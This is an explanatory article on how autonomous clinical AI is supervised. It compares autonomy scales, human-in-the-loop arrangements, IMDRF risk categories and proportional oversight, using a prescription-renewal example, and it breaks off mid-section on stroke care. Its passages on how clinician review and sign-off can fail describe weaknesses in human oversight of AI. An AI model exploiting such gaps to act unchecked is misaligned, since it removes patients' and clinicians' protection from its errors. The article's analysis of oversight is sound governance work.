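# Supervising autonomous AI in patient care when the risk of harm is high

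## What supervision of clinical AI means

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence in patient care. It reads scans, estimates risks, suggests treatments, answers messages and, in a few places since 2026, issues prescriptions. Supervision is whatever people do to keep its errors from harming anyone. They may approve its output, watch it work, check its past decisions or restrict what it can do. Most clinical AI still advises a clinician, who then decides. Supervision is harder when a system acts on a patient itself, or prepares an action so completely that the clinician has little left to do except agree.

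One ordinary request can pass through all of these arrangements. Suppose a 58-year-old woman takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, and asks her clinic to renew it for 90 days. She adds that she has had a dry cough for a month. (Lisinopril gives some patients a cough, and the usual remedy is a different drug.)

Her clinic might use software that advises the doctor. It shows her refill history, home readings and last kidney test on one screen and indicates that a renewal fits the guideline. The doctor reads the screen and the message, considers the cough, and writes whatever prescription seems right.

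The clinic might instead use software that drafts orders. The program reads the message, looks up the pharmacy record and fills in the whole order. The doctor finds it in a queue with forty others and signs it. Nothing reaches the pharmacy without that signature, but the doctor's job has shifted "from decision-maker to AI reviewer", as the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes it.

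In other cases, the software sends the order itself. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describes a chatbot, built by Doctronic, that does this in Utah. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and then either renews the prescription at a local pharmacy or refers the patient to someone else. Safety then depends on whether the software asks about new symptoms and treats one, such as a cough, as a reason to stop. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, raised this worry in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, noting that when a patient who wants a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician works out whether the drug is the cause.

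### The basic terms

Software that advises is called *clinical decision support*. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), defines it as a computerised tool that gives timely, person-specific information to improve care. California's Assembly Bill 1979, which the governor signed in September 2026, also defines the term. According to *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard, the bill's definition covers an AI system whose prediction, recommendation or analysis aids a decision about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Both definitions imply that someone else makes the decision. The California law also forbids clinics and health facilities to let AI independently perform clinical functions that legally require a licence, so from January 2027 a California clinic probably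 could not use software that sends prescription renewals on its own.

*Agentic AI* is software that carries out several steps towards a goal. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four properties: it worked in steps whose results shaped the next step, it used outside tools or databases, it kept a memory of the task, or it divided the work among several modules. Asking a chatbot a single medical question did not qualify. By this test the software that drafts the renewal and the software that sends it are both agents, and they could be the same program with one setting changed. "Agentic" describes how engineers built the software, so the word does not tell a patient how much the clinic lets it do. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise holds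 that a highly agentic system can have little authority if a clinician must approve each action first.

A *medical device*, in US law, is a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can be one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the category, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The statute has four criteria, one of which, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not process medical images or signals. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* gives companies a rule of thumb that software is likely to fall outside device regulation if it works from ordinary clinical information, offers options rather than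 commands, and shows its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate it. Software that advises on the lisinopril probably qualifies, but the maker of software that sends the order would have trouble claiming the exclusion, because that software gives clinicians no options.

A *professional licence* is a state's permission for a person to practise. State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. The FDA regulates products and the states regulate people, which worked well enough until software began to prescribe, because such software is a product doing a licensed person's job. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told KSL that Utah had in effect begun "giving something that is not human a medical license". Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group,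 that would do this openly by having a state license a company to deliver care through AI.

The *standard of care* is the level of care that a reasonably careful clinician would give in the same circumstances. Courts use it to decide whether a clinician was negligent. Under the Cicero bill, which uses almost the same wording, an AI provider would move from a provisional to a full licence once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic bought malpractice insurance that holds its software to a physician's standard.

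A different standard often has nearly the same name. At a November 2025 workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), health-system leaders, developers and federal officials wanted to compare AI with the care that patients actually get in a given place, which for some is none. Only about half of patients receive care that follows the guidelines. A renewal service could therefore improve on what a rural county has today and still fall short of what a careful doctor would have done about the cough. People who argue over whether such a service is "good enough" are sometimes making different comparisons without noticing.

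### Why the matter became pressing

Earlier software could check a refill date but could not hold a conversation with a patient. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies, can question a patient and respond to the answers. A third of Americans now turn to chatbots for medical guidance, according to figures from the research group KFF in The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*.

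Officials who argue for letting software do more most often cite the shortage of clinicians, especially in rural areas. Hypertension is one example of the gap in care. PHTI says that about 120 million US adults have it and that only one in four has it under control.

In January 2026, Utah became the first state to test AI prescription renewals, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). In October, it let an app from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels, with a physician approving the early ones, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported. These permissions are narrow. PHTI still listed AI that starts and adjusts blood-pressure drugs with no clinician involved as hypothetical.

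### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of supervision uses three phrases borrowed from engineering. AMIA's *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a one-page chart, gives their common meanings. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews and approves the output before anything happens, as the doctor does with the drafted renewal. With a *human on the loop*, the software acts by itself while a person supervises and steps in if needed. With a *human out of the loop*, the software decides and acts without human review.

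These phrases are fine as rough descriptions, but they cause trouble when a law or hospital policy treats one as a safeguard, because people disagree on what they mean. In AMIA's chart, *on the loop* implies that somebody could still stop the lisinopril order. In *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online textbook chapter, it means that a person reads the logs afterwards, by which time the patient may have been taking the tablets for a week. The chapter treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the variable that matters for safety, but the phrase doesn't indicate how long that delay is. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines use a different trio, with *human in command* in place of *out of the loop*. *AI in Bio Explained* describes the Commission's terms as separate jobs at different points in a system's life, and warns against treating them as a ranking from more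 to less human involvement.

AMIA calls *in the loop* "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and splits it into four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help design the tool. In the clinical loop, a clinician accepts or overrides its output at the bedside. In the governance loop, an institution decides what to deploy and on what evidence. In the learning loop, someone monitors performance and manages updates. The split is useful, but it also shows how little the phrase alone commits anyone to. A hospital could claim a human in the loop whether a doctor reads every order or a committee approved the renewal software last spring.

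The more serious complaint is that the phrase indicates that a person is present but not whether that person can do any good. For the doctor with forty drafts in the queue, the signature adds very little if the draft omits the cough or if the doctor has ten seconds for each order. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) calls it a fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. Its example is a thyroid nodule that looks like a harmless cyst to the clinician but that an AI tool flags as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. The clinician has the authority to override it, but doing so means extra documentation and, if the tool turns out to be right, liability for a late diagnosis.

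Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a *Lancet* viewpoint of June 2026, which Neil Pakenham-Walsh excerpted for the network Healthcare Information For All. They describe such oversight as closer to symbolic reassurance than to protection. They also point out that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that requiring someone to be constantly available for review is unrealistic from the start.

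These opinion pieces give good reasons why review might fail, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does. The old rule, that clinicians approve AI output before anyone acts on it, also has some merit. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it, and a required signature at least guarantees that one person had the chance to say no. It cannot guarantee *meaningful oversight*, which requires someone with the information, skill, time and authority to change the outcome. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose a similar test in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's summary, they ask whether the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it, and can in practice intervene.

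Critics who agree that oversight by individual clinicians is weak propose different remedies. AMIA wants to keep the clinician as overseer and add institutional monitoring. In an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Nicholson Price of the University of Michigan argues that policymakers should rely less on individual clinicians as overseers. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* calls for rules specific enough to apply on how much autonomy is allowed, when a case must go to a human, and the minimum conditions for human control.

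### Four questions that often get run together

Much of the confusion goes away when four questions about the lisinopril renewal are answered separately: what the software may do, how bad an error would be, who checks the software, and who is accountable for it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in patient care, similarly warns that a single autonomy label hides differences in what a system does, who approves its riskier actions, who can override it, and who remains accountable.

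A clinic can list, task by task, what the software is permitted to do. It might allow renewals at the same dose for stable adults and forbid new drugs and dose changes. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends this sort of division, splitting the workflow into small tasks before deciding who may act on the output of each. The permissions may not match the software's ability, and a mediocre program permitted to do many tasks is more worrying than a very capable one permitted to do few.

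The severity of an error depends mostly on the drug and the patient. Lisinopril can injure a fetus, so a mistaken renewal for a pregnant woman could do grave harm whether a doctor or a program sent it. The dentistry framework likewise treats clinical risk as partly independent of the AI's autonomy, and lists reversibility and patient vulnerability among the factors that affect it.

AMIA's paper states the widely shared principle that greater potential harm calls for more human oversight, but it also states that the degree of human supervision determines how risky a tool is. If "potential harm" and "risk" mean the same thing here, the reasoning is circular. A hospital could add a reviewer, declare the tool low-risk, and conclude that it needs little review. The hospital can avoid this circularity by first judging how much harm an unchecked error could do, and then asking how much of that harm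 a given check would prevent.

Supervision of clinical AI varies by who checks the software's orders and when. A clinician may approve each order beforehand (prior review), watch while the software works (live monitoring), or check some or all of the orders later (retrospective review). Only prior review is certain to happen before an order takes effect.

Accountability is a duty, and the person who checks the AI's work is not always the right person to bear it. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, recalls how the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello described the problem to him. A physician learns to trust software that has been right twenty times in a row, and when it then goes wrong, the patient sues the physician. The law firm Holland &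 Knight, in *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), finds that US states will let AI support care and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable.

A clinician can also be answerable for an order without having checked it. Every prescription from Nolla's acne app carries a clinician's name, although no person writes the prescription. A patient who sees the name might reasonably assume that the clinician had looked at the order. HealthDay reports that after the pilot's first 500 patients, a physician has to check only one prescription in ten, and only after the app has sent it.

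## How clinical autonomy is graded

Several groups have tried to put numbers on differences like the one between drafting the lisinopril renewal and sending it. One of the newest scales comes from Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, which appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. It has five levels, and for the renewal they would look like this:

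- A0, informational support: the software shows the doctor the patient's refill history and last kidney test.
- A1, advisory decision support: it recommends a renewal, and the doctor writes the order.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: it prepares the whole order but releases it only after a clinician authorises that order.
- A3, bounded delegated action: it sends the order itself, within limits that the clinic set in advance, and nobody approves the individual case.
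- A4, adaptive autonomous management: it looks after her blood pressure for months, raising the dose when her readings climb and changing the drug when she reports a cough.

The level depends only on whether the software has authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorised the action in that particular case. Liu and Liu also record how much the output influences the decision, how far the software's work extends over time, and whether its scope can change, but these details don't affect the level.

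### Where advice turns into action

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the *action-enablement boundary*. At A1 the doctor has to turn a recommendation into an order, and will probably think about the drug and the dose while typing them. At A2 the order already exists and needs only a click. Liu and Liu therefore require an authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case before the software releases anything. A doctor who ticks forty drafts and presses "sign all" has given explicit authorisation, but it is hardly informed. The clinic hasn't moved to A3, because the software still can't release an order without the click, but it lacks the review that A2 requires. The scale has no separate level for this, which is a weakness because approval without review is what critics of the human in the loop worry about most.

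The step from A2 to A3 is the *delegation boundary*. Above it, the software acts without "contemporaneous, case-specific authorization". *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, draws the line in the same place and treats drafting an order set for approval and placing an order as different levels of agency. Blanket permission given in advance does not count as contemporaneous authorization. If a medical director signs a protocol in January that covers every stable patient on lisinopril, a renewal the software sends in June is still a delegated action.

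Another problem with A4 is that a permission can become outdated while the software still relies on it. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* argues that nobody can assume an initial authorisation will remain sufficient as the patient's condition and goals change. It proposes a "reauthorization boundary" at which the software's permissions automatically narrow or stop until a person reassesses the case. The software reaches this boundary when circumstances change materially or mistakes become harder to correct. The boundary has to come early enough for the person to notice, work out what the software has done, and fix it. For the woman on lisinopril, a worsening kidney test would be a natural trigger.

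### A level for each task

Liu and Liu grade a "task-action pair" within the workflow where a clinic uses it, so the product itself has no level. One program might be graded A0 when it summarises a chart, A2 when it drafts a prescription and A3 when it answers a question about opening hours. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the real example of inbox tools that route patients' messages, draft replies and, in some configurations, send them.

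Autonomy can vary even within a single task. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes a system that acts alone on patients' cases that meet set criteria and only supports the clinician on the rest. Any single label for that product would be wrong for some of its patients. Such fine grading would create paperwork, since a hospital with dozens of tools would have hundreds of pairs to grade. Liu and Liu include implementation burden among the things independent evaluators still need to assess.

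The grades go into two documents. One is the *automation scope of practice*, which records what the software may do and under what conditions. Its name comes from the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. An entry for the renewal might allow A3 for adults who have been on the same dose for a year, have had a recent kidney test, are not pregnant and report no new symptoms. Everyone else would go to a clinician. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* uses the same term for a four-tier rubric, but its tiers don't correspond to the A grades. Tier 0 holds tasks that a physician must lead because the stakes are high or the output is hard to verify, and tier 1 holds low-risk work such as summaries. A grade of A0 means only that a system informs, not that software shouldn't take over the task.

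The *autonomy safety case* justifies the permission. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Liu and Liu's version ties the authority a clinic grants to evidence from that deployment and to the remaining risks. A vendor's trial in another state would not be enough by itself, and the clinic would have to record risks such as patients forgetting to mention a cough. When the supporting conditions fail, the clinic withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. For example, renewals could drop from A3 to A2 while the link to the pharmacy database is down.

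Most of this may be possible without numbered levels. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US physicians' organisation, released a non-binding framework for agentic AI in October 2026. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises its four topics as clinical function, evidence and risk, authority and oversight, and accountability. The framework's central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A clinic that properly answered the AMA's questions on these topics would have written most of a scope of practice and a safety case, and a numbered level would add only a shorthand.

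### Other scales

The AMA also maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that US physicians use for billing, and has a separate taxonomy for AI in those codes. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, with revisions from May 2026, has three categories. *Assistive* software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score or a classification from them. *Augmentative* software derives one, such as a risk score, which must amount to more than adding or averaging the inputs. *Autonomous* software goes on to interpret the result without a physician's involvement at the time, and it comes in three levels:

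- Level I recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must implement or reject.
- Level II recommends a treatment that will go ahead unless someone stops it, and must give a reasonable opportunity to do so beforehand, for example through an alert.
- Level III starts treatment automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes. Physicians review its performance, typically over many interventions.

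Billing codes can call software "autonomous" even if it does nothing to a patient. A Level I system only advises, and Liu and Liu would put it at A1. The billing label makes sense because a payer needs to know whether a physician did the interpretation. The 2025 edition of the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* classes software as autonomous if, unlike software in the other two categories, it doesn't need a physician's interpretation and report. Its example is retinal imaging software that produces a diagnosis but doesn't treat anyone.

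In 2020, researchers proposed levels for medical AI by analogy with self-driving cars. The levels depend on who monitors and responds to medical events, who is the backup decision-maker, and how narrow the system's field is. At level 3, the AI acts and a clinician serves as backup, much as a driver takes the wheel when the car signals. Level 5 AI would work in any medical setting, which the researchers considered unlikely soon because each new field and population needs its own clinical evaluation. The analogy is weakest for the backup role, because a driver is in the car, while the physician responsible for a prescription renewal may be asleep.

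PHTI built its four levels around blood-pressure drugs. At level 1, a device displays readings. At level 2, the AI recommends a change of medication and a clinician must approve it. At level 3, the AI tells patients to change their dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians intervene only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. Level 4 has no clinician oversight. The scale doesn't mark the action-enablement boundary, since level 2 covers both a suggestion and a finished order awaiting signature. PHTI also holds that the full value of AI requires progress towards levels 3 and 4, but Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain right for a task.

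The dental scale in Sohaib Shujaat's *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 (human-controlled) through L1 (assistive), L2 (advisory), L3 (conditional autonomy) and L4 (high autonomy) to L5 (full operational autonomy within a narrow setting). The software first acts at L3. Shujaat's example is a robot that helps place an implant along a path the dentist has approved, while the dentist watches and can interrupt. Under Liu and Liu's test, that robot would probably still be at A2, because the dentist authorised the path for this particular patient.

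| Scale | Last level at which a person decides each case | First level at which the software acts without case approval | What mainly separates the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Liu | A2 | A3 | Who authorises the particular action |
| AMA billing taxonomy | Autonomous Level I | Autonomous Level II, after a chance to veto | What the software produces, then how a physician can stop it |
| 2020 levels modelled on cars | Level 2 | Level 3 | Who monitors, and who is the backup |
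| PHTI | Level 2 | Level 3 | How much clinicians oversee |
| Dental scale | L2 | L3, though a dentist may have approved the plan | Capability, authority, oversight, setting and risk together |

The scales in the table agree less than the threes suggest, and other scales differ too. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which covers AI agents in general, an A2 agent only makes suggestions and people carry out every action, whereas an A2 system on Liu and Liu's scale has the order ready to send. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels, and its "fully autonomous" one still hands exceptions to humans, which PHTI would call supervised. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) uses "agent" only for its top level, where AI does everything, a much narrower meaning than the usual technical one. A promise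 of "level 2 autonomy" in a hospital contract therefore means almost nothing unless the contract names the scale.

In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), Liu and Liu use a separate scale for machines that touch patients. They argue that a robot must be proven competent, but that the chance of recovering from a failure should limit what it may do. Staff must be able to detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and the damage must stay within bounds. If a robot that repositions patients in bed fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict it, redesign it or refuse to authorise it, however well it usually performs.

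### One program under three kinds of review

Suppose a clinic runs the renewal software so that a doctor reads and signs every order. This arrangement is A2, PHTI level 2 and L2 on the dental scale, and the software is still assistive on the 2020 levels. The billing taxonomy would probably make it autonomous Level I, because the software recommends a specific treatment that a physician must implement or reject. The clinic could truthfully describe the arrangement as both "human-confirmed" and "autonomous".

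Now the clinic lets the orders go straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reads all of them the next morning. The software has crossed the delegation boundary and is at A3. For billing it is Level III, because nobody has a chance to stop an order before it is sent. If the clinic held each order overnight and sent it unless the doctor objected, it would be Level II, but Liu and Liu would still call it A3, since silence is not an authorisation. PHTI's level 3 is the nearest fit, although the doctor reads every order and does not wait for a threshold. On the 2020 levels it is probably 4, because a doctor who arrives the next day is no backup at the moment of decision. The dental scale gives no clear grade. Renewing one drug at one dose is the kind of predefined task found at L3, but L3 also requires a clinician to start the task, and review after the fact belongs to L5. Shujaat warns that the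 scale's features don't rise strictly together.

Finally, the clinic decides that the doctor need read only one order in ten. The software is still A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, but patients have much less protection from its errors. If it wrongly renews 20 prescriptions in a month, a doctor who reads every order has a chance to catch all 20, while a doctor who reads a tenth will see about two. Liu and Liu could reply that the sample size belongs in the scope of practice and the safety case. That seems right, but then readers can learn very little from "A3" alone about how well anyone is supervising the software. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy, and a level alone does not define this either.

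### Two hard cases

Every scale in the table grades a tool as advisory if a person can refuse each recommendation, even when clinicians nearly always accept them. A tool that made 1,000 recommendations and had 20 rejected would still be advisory. Critics would object that such a tool is advisory in name only. Shujaat lists automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, as a risk at L2, and Liu and Liu record decision influence, but neither assigns a tool a higher level as a result.

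It makes more sense to leave the tool at A1 regardless of its acceptance rate, and to measure separately how often clinicians reject its wrong advice. A high acceptance rate may simply mean that the tool is good. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and clinicians rejected 20. The acceptance rate is 98% whether they rejected exactly the wrong ones or rejected 20 at random and most likely caught none of the errors. A level based on acceptance rate could also differ between two hospitals using the same tool with the same permissions.

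A triage tool that reorders a queue is harder to grade. It analyzes images as they arrive and moves the ones that look urgent to the top of the radiologist's list. Moving one patient up moves others down, so the tool does more than inform, even though it prescribes nothing and a radiologist still reads every scan. If each scan takes ten minutes to read and the tool wrongly drops a patient with a brain bleed from third place to twentieth, that patient waits almost three hours longer without anyone having decided on the delay.

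The scales disagree on this case. The billing taxonomy would probably call the tool augmentative, because it sorts scans into classes without making a diagnosis. The 2020 levels would make it assistive, and PHTI's prescribing examples offer no guidance. The dental scale permits no automated changes to the system at L2, so it places the tool at L3 or higher. Liu and Liu's test gives A3 if a change of place in the queue counts as a clinical action, and it should count, because the wait affects the patient. A hospital that wanted A1 could have the tool flag scans and let a person move them. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* handles this case better than most, since it treats triage as a separate task and counts time pressure among the reasons for closer review.

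High autonomy is also a poor guide to harm. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) graded 557 publicly available add-ons for AI agents on both autonomy and clinical impact. Of those with no clinical impact, 63% were at the third of five autonomy levels or above. The clearest concern in the study was a small group that combined high clinical impact with substantial delegated action.

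### Whether raters would agree

A scale is of little use to a regulator or a hospital if two careful people put the same system at different levels. The usual test is to give several raters the same descriptions and measure how much more often they agree than they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters when most products fall into one class, because raters will then often agree by chance. If raters agree on 80% of cases but would agree on 65% by chance, they have achieved only about 43% of the possible improvement over chance.

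No published study appears to have run this test on any of the five scales in the table. Liu and Liu say that independent evaluation must assess classification agreement, among other things. Shujaat states that the dental scale has not been empirically validated or put through a formal consensus process. The 2020 levels come from a short comment that relies on analogy, and PHTI's levels are an exhibit in a workshop report.

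The billing taxonomy has been used heavily. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel that approves billing codes has accepted 43 codes classified under it, up from a single AI code in 2021. More than four years of applications showed that applicants and reviewers needed clearer boundaries, especially between assistive and augmentative, which led to the 2026 revision. Some of the wording changed substantially. The 2025 edition gave a "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of an autonomous conclusion, while the current text lists "likelihood of" among the phrases that assistive software may use.

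The only numbers that bear on how consistently autonomy is graded come from a different scale, and they are discouraging. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorted 8,532 registered studies by autonomy. It placed 184 trials at Level 4, which covers systems that adjust something such as an infusion rate or a ventilator setting without a person authorising each change. A second label in the paper, "semi-autonomous clinical operation", was meant to identify the same kind of system but was applied to only 6 trials. The paper attributes the gap to inconsistent free-text descriptions in the source data and recommends using the larger figure.

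## How the risk of harm sets the amount of oversight

An autonomy level describes what software may do. To decide how closely to supervise the software, a hospital also needs to know how badly an error could hurt a patient. Regulators usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as does *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Supervision also depends on whether the harm is reversible and on how much time people have to notice and correct the error.

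These properties don't always go together. If software renews lisinopril for the woman with the dry cough, the harm is fairly likely but mild, and her doctor has weeks to undo it by changing the drug. If software renews it for a pregnant woman, the error is much rarer but the injury to the fetus may be permanent. If software wrongly reports no bleeding on a stroke patient's brain scan, a doctor may within minutes give a clot-dissolving drug that can't be withdrawn once given.

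The time available to catch an error depends partly on where in a patient's care the software works. An error in triage may come to light at a later step, such as the doctor's examination. An insulin pump that sets its own dose works at the last step, so a mistake may go unnoticed until it affects the patient. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety and performance of medical AI devices?* explains that European law puts software in the top risk class if decisions based on it may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.

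Probability is the hardest part to estimate. IMDRF finds no broad consensus on how to calculate the chance that software will fail, and suggests setting it to 1. The hospital would then assume that the renewal software will miss the cough, and estimate how often a patient would come to harm as a result. IMDRF also wants the risk category settled before anyone adds safeguards, which prevents the circular reasoning in AMIA's paper.

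### The regulators' grid

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts medical software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The category depends on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
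| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious if accuracy matters mainly to avoid unnecessary procedures, such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment prevents irreversible long-term effects. The AI's output "treats or diagnoses" when it leads to action immediately or soon. It "drives" management when it guides the next test or treatment, as triage does, and "informs" management when it lays out options or gathers information without triggering near-term action.

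Software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant is in Category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the doctor's other information, is in Category III.

The blood-pressure renewal could fall anywhere from Category I to Category IV on the grid. High blood pressure is arguably a serious condition, since treating it helps prevent strokes. Software that only shows the doctor the options would then be in Category I, and software that sends the order would be in Category III. IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without a specialist's support, so a chatbot that a patient uses on her own to renew the drug could reach Category IV.

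Regulators have borrowed from the grid, although IMDRF states that it is not a regulatory classification. *Regulating cancer risk prediction* reports that Canada's regulator uses the same three kinds of condition. A table in *The Italian landscape of digital therapeutics in a European context* shows how European guidance matches each cell to a legal class.

The IMDRF grid is an imperfect guide to supervision because it measures the urgency of the disease, which can differ from how quickly an error causes harm. IMDRF puts a calculator for mealtime insulin doses in Category II because diabetes treatment is not normally time-critical, but an insulin overdose can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours.

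The grid also puts software in a lower category when a human is meant to judge its output, regardless of whether anyone is in a position to do so. In a critical condition, software that informs a doctor is two categories below software that treats or diagnoses. IMDRF's 2014 document lists the user's reliance on the output and ability to detect errors in it among the factors that affect safety, but neither changes the category. The 2025 document partly addresses this by calling for manufacturers to describe the software's degree of autonomy. Its suggested questions include whether the user has enough time to review the basis for the output.

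### Risk tiers for AI agents

Xu and colleagues, in their survey of healthcare agents, sort applications by how severe and how direct the harm from an error could be:

- R0, administrative and operational: errors mainly disrupt workflow, privacy or compliance.
- R1, patient-facing information: errors may mislead patients but don't directly drive clinical decisions.
- R2, clinical decision support: errors may affect diagnosis, triage or treatment, even if a clinician signs off.
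- R3, direct or time-critical action: errors may cause immediate harm.

The worst plausible harm in an application's intended workflow determines its tier. This matters most for software that looks administrative, because a hospital that thought of it as paperwork would put it in R0. AMIA describes a patient whose insurer used AI to decide in advance whether to pay for care. The denials delayed treatment, and the patient fell and broke a hip before the clinician could reach a human reviewer.

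The tiers partly measure autonomy because they include directness. A drafted lisinopril renewal is R2. The same renewal sent without a signature might be R3 if a prescription counts as a direct intervention, even though the drug and the possible injury are the same. A hospital could therefore lower the tier by adding a reviewer, which brings back the circularity that IMDRF's rule avoids.

Xu and colleagues also suggest minimum controls for each combination of autonomy and risk. Software that only makes suggestions should disclose its uncertainty and link its claims to evidence. Software that acts within limits should pass rule-based checks first and get explicit human authorization for high-risk actions. Fully autonomous software needs real-time supervision and a way to stop it immediately. These controls vary much more with autonomy than with risk. Autonomous software, for instance, has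 the same controls at R2 and R3. The table is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't show how much oversight should increase with risk.

### The principle of proportional oversight

In general, AMIA proposes more human oversight where the potential harm is greater, and the highest level of regulatory scrutiny for systems that are fully autonomous or that act directly on patient data alone. Its *Proposed Policy Positions* is undated but cites a government web page dated April 1, 2026, so it is from April 2026 or later. AMIA (2026) had already made a broader request for transparent oversight aligned with risk, in a February 23 comment to the US Department of Health and Human Services.

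*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes scaling governance with both the AI's autonomy and the clinical consequences, and excludes administrative automation that has no plausible effect on care. The AMA is less willing to vary the amount of oversight and calls physician oversight essential "whenever AI is used in patient care".

AMIA states the principle without spelling out the argument for it. The argument seems to need these premises:

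1. The software will sometimes make errors that would harm patients.
2. People who review its work will catch some of those errors.
3. Catching an error prevents more harm when the error is severe.
4. Review doesn't do enough harm of its own to cancel the benefit.

Software could in principle make so few errors that review would catch little, but a developer would need evidence from real care to show this. According to IMDRF's 2014 document, testing alone cannot establish that software is safe in operation. A very low error rate on a benchmark is weak evidence of how software will perform in a clinic, where patients may forget to mention a symptom such as a cough. Of the 223 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 103 relied mainly on benchmark datasets and 38 on simulations, while only 6 were pilot deployments and 6 were prospective studies with real patients.

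Reviewers catch some errors but miss others, possibly including the most dangerous ones, which weakens the case for human review. IMDRF notes that a fast-moving disease can leave the user less able to reflect on the output. Human review could therefore be least reliable in emergencies, when the high risk calls for the most oversight. There are still good reasons to increase oversight as risk rises. Even a reviewer who catches one fatal error in five is worth having if the review does little harm. Oversight can also go beyond approval of individual outputs to include the institutional monitoring that AMIA wants.

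The third premise holds when other things are equal, but often they aren't. A severe error that takes weeks to do damage may be safe to catch the next day, while a moderate error that acts in minutes must be caught beforehand. The effort put into catching errors should therefore depend on their severity, and the timing of checks on how long there is to correct them. Reviewers also have limited time, and a hospital that has doctors check every low-risk draft may leave them too little for the dangerous ones. The premise therefore supports moving reviewers towards severe cases more clearly than it supports hiring more of them.

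### When review does harm

The premise that review does little harm is the easiest to dispute. In acute stroke, doctors must quickly find out whether the cause is a clot or a bleed, because a clot-dissolving drug can save brain tissue if the cause is a clot but worsen the bleeding if it is a bleed. If a patient with a clot waits twenty minutes for a specialist to confirm the software's reading, the patient loses some of the tissue the drug could have saved.

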